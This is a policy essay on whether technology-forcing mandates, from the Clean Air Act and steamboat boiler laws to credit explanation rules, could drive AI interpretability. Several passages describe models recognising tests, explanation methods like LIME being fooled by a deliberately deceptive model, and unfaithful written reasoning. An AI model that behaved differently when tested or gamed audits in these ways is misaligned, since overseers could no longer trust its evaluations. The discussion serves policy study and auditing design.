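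In *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005), Gerard and Lave examined how the Clean Air Act brought advanced emissions controls into American cars. In their 2007 comparison with airbags, they attribute the difference between the two cases to politics and to how the two agencies carried out their mandates, rather than to the cost or complexity of the technologies. The safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, while the EPA couldn't postpone its deadlines by more than a year without Congress. Carmakers therefore had reason to keep lobbying the safety agency.

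Lee and colleagues aren't fully persuaded, because putting a device in some early cars doesn't prove that the whole system is ready for mass production. Their objection is reasonable, and the poor sales can't have helped. But carmakers also said that emissions control wasn't ready, and a deadline that was hard to move made them find out whether that was true. Any AI regulator that can postpone its own rules will face the same pressure to do so.

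It is also unclear how much the mandate contributed to the eventual success of airbags. John Graham, who interviewed people involved, gave most of the credit to customers who had become willing to pay for safety. But the government had reinstated its rule in 1984 and phased it in from the 1987 model year, requiring manufacturers to install airbags or another form of passive protection.

The interlock worked as designed, but it failed because it controlled the user rather than the product, and did so every time anyone started the car. Developers could meet similar resistance if an AI safeguard often interrupted legitimate work.

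### Mandates that wait for an invention

A legislature can avoid setting an impossible deadline by making the mandate take effect only once somebody has invented the technology. New Jersey tried this in 2002 with "smart guns", handguns that only an authorised user can fire. Its law banned dealers in the state from selling any other new handguns starting three years after a smart gun went on sale anywhere in the United States.

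The law gave almost everyone in the gun business a reason to keep smart guns off the market. A manufacturer that sold one would trigger a ban on its own ordinary handguns in New Jersey, and gun owners elsewhere would blame it for the ban. In 2014 a Maryland dealer dropped plans to sell a German smart gun, the Armatix iP1, after receiving death threats. New Jersey never enforced the mandate, and in 2019 replaced it with a much milder rule that requires dealers to stock at least one smart gun once the state has approved a model.

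California had used a similar trigger for car exhaust with better results. A 1963 law required exhaust controls on new cars one year after the state certified that practical devices existed at a reasonable cost. In March 1964 the carmakers said they couldn't install any before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them submitted by independent suppliers. By August the carmakers had found that they could meet the 1966 deadline with their own devices.

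The triggers were similar, but the inventors had different interests. California's suppliers sold no cars, so the mandate could only bring them customers. In the end it didn't, because the carmakers used engine adjustments and air pumps instead of the suppliers' converters. In New Jersey, the companies best placed to sell the invention had the most to lose from it.

This matters for proposals to require the best available interpretability method as soon as one exists. A frontier developer might delay publishing a method that would slow its own releases, and Delaney and colleagues noted that companies may fear progress will bring rules sooner. A specialist such as Goodfire would have the opposite interest, as long as developers couldn't punish it the way Engelhard said Chrysler had done.

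### Compliance only during the test

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests for its diesel cars. The cars' software recognised test conditions from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. It ran the nitrogen oxide controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road, because the controls made the cars less attractive to drive. According to *Shifting Gears* (Gessner, 2025), it emerged in the following years that cheating was common among manufacturers and affected tests in both the United States and Europe.

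Before selling a car, a manufacturer had to show that its emissions equipment would last for the car's useful life, which was 120,000 miles by the 2000s. Regulators and manufacturers later tested cars that customers had been driving, and regulators could order a recall at the manufacturer's expense. But the official tests followed a standard laboratory procedure, which the software could recognise. Researchers in West Virginia exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

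Most of the reduction in emissions under the Clean Air Act was real, despite Volkswagen's fraud. But the fraud shows what can happen when a regulator measures a result in only one setting and the result matters everywhere. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the software to cheat, whereas AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### Steam boilers

In the early nineteenth century, boilers on American steamboats often exploded, and engineers disagreed about why. Some thought that overheated boilers produced hydrogen, which then ignited. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test such theories and disproved the hydrogen one, but a mature science of heat and steam was still decades away.

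Congress passed a law on steamboat boilers after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people. The law required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe", and it left local judges to find the inspectors. People who understood steamboats had usually invested in them, which disqualified them from the job. Explosions continued, and in 1852 Congress passed a much more specific law. It listed the permitted boiler materials, capped the pressure, required licences for pilots and engineers, and required inspectors to test every boiler by filling it with water under pressure to see whether it held.

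The water test didn't require a theory of explosions. Too much pressure bursts a boiler whatever causes the pressure, and a boiler that withstands a test well above its working pressure will probably hold in service. Russell's argument that lawmakers can write necessary conditions for safety without knowing the sufficient ones applies well to boilers.

Even good rules needed competent inspectors. The *Sultana* had a badly repaired boiler and was carrying several times its permitted number of passengers when it exploded in 1865. Well over a thousand people died in the worst maritime disaster in American history. In 1871 Congress set up a central inspection service with uniform qualifications.

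The steamboat laws mostly spread precautions that careful owners already took, so they are weak evidence that mandates lead to inventions. They are better evidence that a government can reduce a danger before scientists fully understand it. But this approach depends on measuring something that indicates the danger, as pressure did for boilers. Researchers have not found anything as simple to measure for a model that might deceive its operators.

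### What patent records show

Economists have tried to measure whether strict rules increase invention in general. Many count patents, which are an imperfect measure because companies don't patent everything and many patents are worth little.

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, collected 2,098 successful American patent applications for car emissions control from 1970 to 1998. They measured the strictness of the rules by the estimated cost of the equipment that carmakers needed to comply. Leaving out the control variables, their model is roughly:

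expected patents = exp(*a* + *b* × compliance cost in the previous year)

Both *a* and *b* can vary by period. A positive *b* means companies applied for more patents when compliance cost more. It was positive and statistically significant for 1970 to 1973 and for 1990 to 1993, when Congress had passed its two most demanding laws, and it was larger in the first period. It was slightly negative for 1978 to 1981, after Congress had postponed the limits. Through most of the 1980s, when the limits weren't getting stricter, companies applied for fewer than 50 of these patents a year. The effect of compliance costs appeared among both carmakers and their suppliers.

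The pattern fits the history well, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Compliance cost is an imperfect measure of how strict a rule was, because it partly reflects how expensive the chosen technology was. The result also depends on dividing the years into periods. In their companion study of emissions and safety, Lee and colleagues estimated one average effect for all the years and found no significant link between compliance cost and emissions patents. They argue that the quiet 1980s hid the link, which is plausible. The same study did find a link for safety technology, specifically for airbags but not for seat belts, which carmakers already knew how to make. The airbag mandate may therefore have led to inventions even while it was failing to get airbags into cars.

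Gessner has better evidence about cause and effect, from more recent rules on carbon dioxide. The European Union limited the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars to 130 grams per kilometre for 2015 and 95 grams for 2020. A simple comparison of carmakers would mislead, because a company that starts to make electric cars both lowers its emissions and looks for suppliers with electric expertise. Gessner therefore used the Volkswagen scandal. Many carmakers had relied on diesel cars to meet the limit, because they emit less carbon dioxide than petrol cars. After the scandal, the diesel share of new European cars fell from more than 50% in 2014 to 34% in 2019 for the carmakers in the study. Those that had relied most on diesel were suddenly further from meeting the limit, for reasons that had little to do with their suppliers' research plans.

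Gessner measured the pressure on a carmaker as the ratio of its average emissions to the 2020 limit, so one percentage point is about one gram per kilometre. When that ratio rose by one percentage point, an exposed supplier applied for 11.2% more patents on low-emission technology the following year, or 1.34 more for the average supplier, which applied for about 12 a year. Carmakers under more pressure also became more likely to buy from suppliers with relevant expertise.

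The effect came from suppliers that already had expertise in low-emission technology, and electric cars were already on sale when the study began. The finding is therefore strong evidence that a strict rule can redirect companies towards a technology somebody already understands, but it provides little evidence on whether a rule can produce new understanding. Interpretability has some of the necessary specialists, but they don't yet have a product that does what a strict rule would require.

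### Whether regulation pays for itself

The business scholar Michael Porter made a more ambitious claim, now called the Porter hypothesis. In 1995 he and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead to innovations that offset the cost of compliance, and can give domestic companies a lead over foreign rivals. Some cases fit the hypothesis. When the United States banned certain ozone-depleting chemicals from aerosol cans, for example, manufacturers developed pump sprays that were cheaper than the cans they replaced. Critics, including the economist Karen Palmer, reply that such savings seldom cover the cost of compliance.

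The car studies support only a narrow version of the hypothesis, that certain kinds of regulation stimulate innovation. American companies patented more than would be expected from their foreign rivals' patenting, but only in the early 1970s. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, call the advantage temporary. More patents don't necessarily mean more profit, and the extra research may have displaced other work. Volvo, a Swedish company, was the first to sell cars with the three-way converter. A country that regulated AI strictly couldn't count on its own developers being the first to comply.

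A mandate can be worth having even if companies never recover the cost, because other people benefit. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023) reports that emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen by more than 99% since standards began in 1967. Based on several research designs and half a century of data, it attributes most of the fall to the standards and estimates that tighter ones would increase social welfare.

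They also find that the standards were not a cost-effective way to clean the air, partly because they did nothing to remove older vehicles, which produce most of the emissions. Higher registration fees for dirty vehicles would do more good. Rules that apply only to new AI models would likewise leave older models in use, especially those whose parameters people have already downloaded.

### When mandates succeed

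Six conditions explain most of the differences between these cases. The cases are few, mostly American and mostly about cars, so the conditions are closer to a checklist than a theory.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator can measure the result it wants. | Exhaust limits in grams per mile; water tests for boilers | The 1838 steamboat law, which didn't define "safe" | Partly. Evaluators can test for some dangerous abilities, but there is no accepted measure of understanding or of general controllability. |
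| Somebody has a method that works on a small scale. | Converters before 1970 | Three-way control of nitrogen oxides in 1970, which took longer and began with a weaker limit | Partly. Developers can monitor and restrict models, but nobody can show that a frontier model has no hidden aims. |
| The companies able to invent the technology gain from doing so. | Engelhard, Honda and Volvo | New Jersey's smart-gun law | Mostly. Specialists can sell tools, and a developer that complied first could sell while its rivals waited. |
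| Companies believe the deadline will hold. | The Clean Air Act, for the most part | Passive restraints in the 1970s | No. No law sets a deadline for achieving either property. |
| Products behave in the test as they do in use. | Boilers, and most cars | Volkswagen's diesels | Doubtful, since some models recognise tests. |
| Users will put up with the result. | Converters, which also allowed better mileage | The seat-belt interlock | Probably for reliability, less certainly for safeguards that interrupt work. |

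A legislature can influence several of these conditions. It can set a deadline that an agency cannot move, and reward the first company to comply. It can pay for better tests and, as the EPA did with its hearings, make rivals and suppliers testify about what is possible. It also has to allow for error. *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, by Carlson and Burtraw, argues that climate policy must outlast the coalition that passed it and still adapt to new information. The interim limits of 1973 did both fairly well, because they gave carmakers another year without removing the need for converters.

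No legislature can create a measure of success or a working laboratory method by decree. The carmakers of 1970 already had both for two of the three pollutants. AI developers are in a comparable position for some parts of control, such as monitoring their agents. On interpretability, they are closer to the engineers of the 1830s, who had begun to rule out wrong theories of why boilers explode. But steamboat inspectors could at least test a boiler under pressure, and interpretability has no comparable test.

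## What explanation laws have produced

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to tell rejected applicants why they were refused credit. European law also gives people some rights to an explanation when a computer makes an important decision about them. These laws mostly cover systems far simpler than frontier models, but they are the closest existing experiment in requiring AI to be understandable.

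### American credit law

In 1976 Congress required lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or to say how to get them. A lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low. Under Regulation B, which implements the law, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later quoted those words to lenders using AI.

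Regulation B requires lenders to give faithful but very short explanations. According to its official commentary, a lender can write "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender needs to know which inputs lowered the score most, but not why the model treats them as it does.

Even so, the duty rules out some models, because a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if it can't get true reasons out of it. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they couldn't excuse a missing explanation by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand", as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the bureau's sample checklist of reasons when the items on it are inaccurate. A legal blog post,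 Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), accused the bureau of "overt suspicion" towards AI, but both circulars mostly applied an old rule to new models.

### Enforcement since 2025

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The bureau didn't dispute what either circular said about refusals in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so made compliance easier, and that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require. The duty to give reasons remains law. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination and special lending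 programmes.

States can still act, as Massachusetts did in July 2025 when it reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes in unusual detail how the lender produced its explanations. Earnest denies the allegations, which also include discrimination.

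Employees who rejected an application by hand had to choose the reasons from a drop-down menu. The state alleged that the menu lacked some of the factors Earnest's models used, such as school rank and type of degree, so employees picked another reason. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. Sometimes it produced nothing specific, and an employee had to work out why another model had declined the application, without any insight into that model.

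Only the second problem comes from opacity. People had chosen the variables and weights in one of Earnest's early models, a scorecard, so staff could in principle have read the true reasons from it. An interpretable model doesn't guarantee that applicants get the true reason if the company's form has no box for that reason. Under the settlement, Earnest must record the inputs and prediction for each application, test its models for discrimination every year, and adopt policies for complying with Regulation B. Other lenders could do all this with existing methods.

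Federal bank supervisors also remain interested in AI. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, and another regulator, the OCC, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Under a new Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). A bank can list its data without knowing which items mattered, so this part of the law is easier to meet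 with an opaque model than Regulation B is.

### How lenders complied

Some lenders kept their models simple, using points-based scorecards on which anyone can see where an applicant lost points. *A Risk-based Approach to AI Regulation* (Grieman and Early, 2023) notes that linear models and simple rules are common in high-stakes fields where people need to interpret the result. But lenders already used scorecards before 1976, so it is hard to know how much the law did to keep them in use.

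Others constrained complex models. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax announced NeuroDecision, a neural network for credit scoring that could supply reasons for a refusal. In an ordinary neural network, a longer credit history might raise one applicant's score and lower another's. Equifax restricted its network so that each input could push the score in only one direction, which lets a lender give reasons that make sense to the applicant. This is probably the best example of an explanation law leading to new technology, because Equifax designed the restriction with the refusal notice in mind.

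A third group left the model complex and added explanations afterwards. Zest AI, which sells lending models, calculates how much each input contributed to a score. In 2022 the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools from several companies on credit models. Some tools identified inputs that mattered to the decision, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything.

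These cases don't show what lenders would have done without the law. Bank regulators had separately told banks to understand and validate their models, and lenders also want to find costly errors. No study appears to have separated the effect of the refusal notice from these other pressures.

### The European rules

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in a non-binding introductory passage, so legal scholars spent years arguing over whether the right existed.

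The EU Court of Justice largely settled the argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

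The court thus treated the most complete disclosure as a poor explanation, for much the same reason that Russell thinks disclosing a model's parameters would achieve little. The court's suggested alternative doesn't require anyone to look inside the model.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions covering accuracy and limitations. Article 86 lets a person harmed by a significant decision ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

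Articles 13 and 86 were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. They didn't explicitly postpone Article 86, but it depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system, so it will probably have little effect before then. It is too early to judge the effects of either article.

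### Whether the GDPR led to new research

The debate over the GDPR produced one influential method. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 rather than £30,000.

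To find the change, a computer searches for an imaginary applicant *x′* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

*λ*·(*f*(*x′*) − *y*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the real applicant, *f* is the model, and *y* is the result the applicant wanted. The first term is large if the imaginary applicant doesn't get that result. The second measures how different the two applicants are, with each input scaled by how much it normally varies. The computer raises *λ* until the imaginary applicant gets close enough to the desired result.

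The title of the 2017 paper refers to explanations "without opening the black box" and mentions the GDPR. The law clearly influenced this research, and eight years later the court described something very similar as a possible way to comply. But the wider growth of explanation research had other causes. LIME, a popular explanation method, appeared in 2016, and DARPA began funding explainable AI in 2017 for military reasons. Neural networks were also spreading quickly, which gave researchers more to explain. No study appears to show how much of this work would have happened without the GDPR.

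The law also influenced the kind of explanation researchers looked for. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. A good counterfactual lets an applicant do all of this without making the model any less opaque.

### One refused loan

An example shows how much the answer depends on the method. Suppose a bank's scorecard starts everyone at 500 points. It adds 2 points for each $1,000 of income and 4 for each year of credit history. It subtracts 3 points for each percentage point of income spent on debt payments and 30 for each missed payment. Applicants need 480 points to get a loan. One applicant scores 448, so the bank refuses.

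A feature-attribution method divides a result among the inputs. For a scorecard, this means multiplying each input's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and a comparison group's. Under the commentary on Regulation B, the comparison group can be either applicants who only just passed or all applicants.

| Input | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Points lost against them | Average of all applicants | Points lost against them |
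|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $42,000 | $44,000 | 4 | $60,000 | 36 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 38% | 33% | 15 | 34% | 12 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Credit history | 2 years | 4 years | 8 | 9 years | 28 |
| Total | | | 33 | | 91 |

Debt is the main reason for the refusal when the bank compares the applicant with people who barely passed, but income is the main reason and debt the least important when it compares the applicant with everyone who applied. The bank knows everything about this model and has calculated both answers correctly.

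Neither answer tells the applicant what would have reversed the decision. The shortfall is 32 points, so cutting debt payments from 38% to 27% of income would have been enough. Removing the missed payment would have added only 30 points. If a method changes income but holds the debt percentage fixed, it will show that the applicant needed to earn $16,000 more. But if the applicant earned more and kept the same debts, that percentage would fall too, so about $7,500 more would be enough. A counterfactual that ignores this connection applies the formula correctly but misleads the applicant about how much more they needed to earn.

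Complex models add another problem because inputs can act together. Suppose the bank takes off another 40 points only when someone has both high debt and a missed payment. Removing either one would restore all 40 points, so a method that removes one input at a time attributes 40 points to each. A method that starts with a clean record and adds one problem at a time attributes no points to either. Shapley values, the basis of the popular SHAP method, average over every order in which the inputs could be added and attribute 20 points to each. A law that requires the "principal reasons" doesn't specify which of these methods to use.

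### Explanations that comply and mislead

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared several popular explanation methods and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed, who used these methods, had no principled way to choose between them. A company that is free to choose its method can therefore pick the explanation that looks best.

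Any explanation has to simplify without misrepresenting the model, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls the approximation dilemma. Some methods don't even approximate the model. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image a classifier supposedly relied on. When they replaced the classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, some methods still highlighted almost the same parts. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) cites this work as one reason to doubt that explanations added afterwards are reliable.

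A company can also produce misleading explanations on purpose. LIME creates many artificial applicants similar to the real one, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can detect these artificial applicants. Using German loan data, they built a model that judged real people by their sex but switched to a harmless factor, loan payments as a share of income, when it detected LIME's inputs. LIME then usually named the harmless factor. The attack often worked on SHAP too, though less reliably.

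Volkswagen did essentially the same thing with emissions tests. A regulator with access to the model could detect the deception by changing only the sex on real applications and checking whether the decisions changed, but an applicant who has only a one-page letter couldn't.

Explanation laws still have some use. An explanation can help people spot a debt that isn't theirs, and the Massachusetts investigators could compare Earnest's stated reasons with the factors in its models. But the benefit depends on whether someone can check the explanation against the model.

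### What required explanations cost in accuracy

If lenders or developers have to use models that people can understand, they may have to accept more mistakes. According to *Disciplining Deliberation*, the conflict arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Whether that is so varies from task to task, and the reason is easiest to see by splitting a model's error in two:

error = lowest error possible with the permitted models + extra error from learning from limited data

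A rule that permits fewer models can't reduce the first part of the error, but it can reduce the second, because simple models are less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Suppose the two parts are 10% and 5% for an unrestricted model, and 12% and 2% for an interpretable one. The interpretable model then has the lower total error, 14% compared with 15%. With far more data, the second part might shrink to 1% for the unrestricted model and 0.5% for the interpretable one, and the unrestricted model would have the lower total, 11% compared with 12.5%. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows that either outcome can occur, and adds that finding a good interpretable model may take more computation.

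The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has collected cases in which interpretable models matched or beat opaque ones. *Transparent AI* accepts this for fairly simple relationships but expects interpretable models to fall further behind where a model has to find subtle patterns in complex data. Credit records mostly involve simple relationships, while ordinary language is full of subtle patterns.

Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, measured how much accuracy a language model loses when it is made interpretable. They forced BERT, a model much smaller and older than today's frontier models, to classify texts using eight concepts that people had defined. Accuracy fell from 68.68% to 60.75% on insurance claims and from 84.16% to 77.41% on beer reviews, an average loss of 7.34 percentage points. The model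 made about a quarter more mistakes on the insurance claims and over 40% more on the reviews.

Versions that learned their own concepts matched the unrestricted model, so the loss came from making the model use people's concepts, not from making it use concepts at all. Kenny and Shah also ran a pilot with eight insurance claims adjusters, who worked faster with the restricted model than with no AI. This is an early result from one small model, two tasks and very few users, so 7.34 points is not an estimate of the loss a law would cause in a frontier developer's models.

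Later work complicates the finding about learned concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that models which learn concepts without human labels are especially likely to lose accuracy, because developers have to constrain them heavily to make the concepts meaningful. Some developers recover the accuracy by adding a side channel, a route from the input to the answer that bypasses the concepts. Researchers still need to study how this affects interpretability, according to the survey. The danger is that the model could display understandable concepts while the side channel determined the answer.

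*AI for Regulatory Affairs* (2025) compared simple models, deep learning and language models on classifying medical devices. It also finds that priorities conflict, but notes that more interpretability doesn't always mean less accuracy. Nobody seems to have repeated Kenny and Shah's experiment on a frontier model. Mohammadi (2025) argues in a dissertation that requiring full explainability everywhere may sometimes harm consumers. The evidence supports this argument more for language tasks than for credit scoring, where using a simple model often sacrifices little accuracy.

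### From credit scores to general-purpose models

Lenders could satisfy Regulation B partly because a credit model has a short list of named inputs and one output. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that policymakers designed many of their tools for such task-specific systems. A general-purpose model might assess loans and also write children's stories. It reads free text, so a lender using one may have no list of factors from which to pick four. The paper recommends regulating what people use these models for, rather than the models themselves.

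Credit law requires the lender to explain a refusal, and the lender can comply by using a scorecard instead of an AI model. This limits the law's influence on frontier developers. A developer whose model can't supply good reasons for a refusal loses some lending business but can still sell the same model to everyone else. It therefore has a commercial reason to work on explanations, but a much weaker one than carmakers had to reduce exhaust emissions.

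Language models also make it easy to produce an explanation. The computer scientist Hima Lakkaraju calls them "deceptively explainable" in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Doctors found models' explanations for medical judgements convincing and recognised the reasons as ones they would use. But when researchers changed the factors cited in a model's explanation, its answer stayed the same. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that explanations can also omit factors that do affect the answer. They arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always "A", which led models to choose "A" more often. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

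A law that required only a clear and plausible reason would be easier to satisfy with a frontier model than with an old scorecard, because the model can write the reason itself. To ensure that the reason is faithful to how the model made its decision, the law would have to require evidence, such as a test showing that changing the named factor changes the output. Such a test covers one decision at a time and can't establish how the model will behave in untested situations, which is why some researchers study its internal mechanisms instead.

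## Whether understanding can be written into a test

A legislature that wanted developers to study those mechanisms would need a way to tell whether the developers understood them. Exhaust limits worked because inspectors could measure grams per mile, but understanding has no such unit. The World Economic Forum's checklist for governments buying AI mentions explaining "exactly how a machine-learning model has arrived at a result", which no supplier could do for a frontier model. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* examines this checklist and a Canadian one, and warns that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection". It finds that engineers have many measures of data and model quality but still lack good ways to examine the internal workings of large models.

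### How researchers look inside a model

When a language model processes text, each neuron produces a number for each word or part of a word. Researchers say a neuron fires when this number is far from zero. They try to work out what makes it fire and how its firing changes the output.

Many researchers study features, the combinations of neurons that correspond to a single idea. They can test a feature by changing its strength. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model's replies mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations, according to Amodei. A circuit is a group of features that act in sequence. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to activate an Austin feature. By April 2025 researchers had traced only a small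 number of circuits, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, using labelled examples, to detect one thing they have chosen in advance, such as a harmful request. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, instead reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably shows intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

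The easiest method is to read the reasoning that frontier models usually write out before they answer a hard problem. A person or another AI model can check this reasoning for signs of trouble. But the reasoning is itself an output of the model, so it can leave out what led to the answer.

### The neuron findings of late 2026

Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", citing an image model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers at OpenAI that year rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

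Opinion began to shift in January 2026, when *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers could trace circuits directly through neurons, using no more units than with features from sparse autoencoders. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further that October. Cammarata estimates that 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative firing separately. Many neurons that look like random mixtures turn out to have developed from one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

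*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a later paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another open model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron that adds the name "John" in prompts about two unrelated topics: John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the Gospel writer John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

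Several groups reached similar results with different methods and models, so neurons are probably more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. It is less clear how much this helps with frontier models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports tests of 23 open models, in which larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word, but more neurons overall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside AI companies knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret. The results also depend on which texts researchers use, and safety researchers worry most about unusual texts.

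Even a complete list of a model's neurons and what each one does would not be enough to predict how the model will behave. Someone could know that it has neurons for passwords, deadlines and apologies and still not know when it would break into a computer.

### Progress towards Anthropic's goal

Amodei's goal for 2027, that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems, is hard to assess because nobody knows how many problems a model has. The available evidence suggests it is still some way off. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that researchers had altered.

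Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025).

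This needn't mean the research is failing, since companies now have real misbehaviour to investigate and tools that help with that are valuable. But a law requiring full mechanistic understanding would demand something that two leading teams no longer treat as their main aim. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), whose author used to think otherwise, argues that interpretability is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. A regulator would therefore have to measure something narrower.

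### Share of behaviour explained

A regulator could require developers to explain a minimum share of what their models do. Tigges and colleagues show how it might measure that share. They wrote a short description of what a neuron does, switched the neuron off, and had another AI model imitate it using only the description. When the neuron fired strongly, the imitation repaired 73% of the damage it could have repaired. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time.

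A developer that passed would have shown that its descriptions capture what the parts of the model do on ordinary text, but an average can hide the behaviour that matters. If a model concealed its own mistakes in one conversation out of 10,000, an explanation that missed this completely could still be right about 99.99% of conversations.

The developer could also improve its score without understanding the network any better, by choosing easy texts or writing vague descriptions. The 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, and it is much easier to tell passages about Colorado from random ones than from passages about Utah. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and shouldn't become a target. A regulator could choose the texts itself. It could also repeat the procedure on a network with random parameters, as Adebayo's team did with image classifiers.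 If the score barely fell, the explanations would be useless as evidence of what the original network had learned.

### Finding planted flaws

The exercise in which Anthropic's teams looked for a planted flaw could also become a standard. The regulator would hire a team to plant a different hidden flaw in each of several copies of a model and leave other copies unaltered. The developer's auditors would then have to find the flaws without knowing which copies had them. Without the unaltered copies, an auditor who called every copy flawed would get a perfect score.

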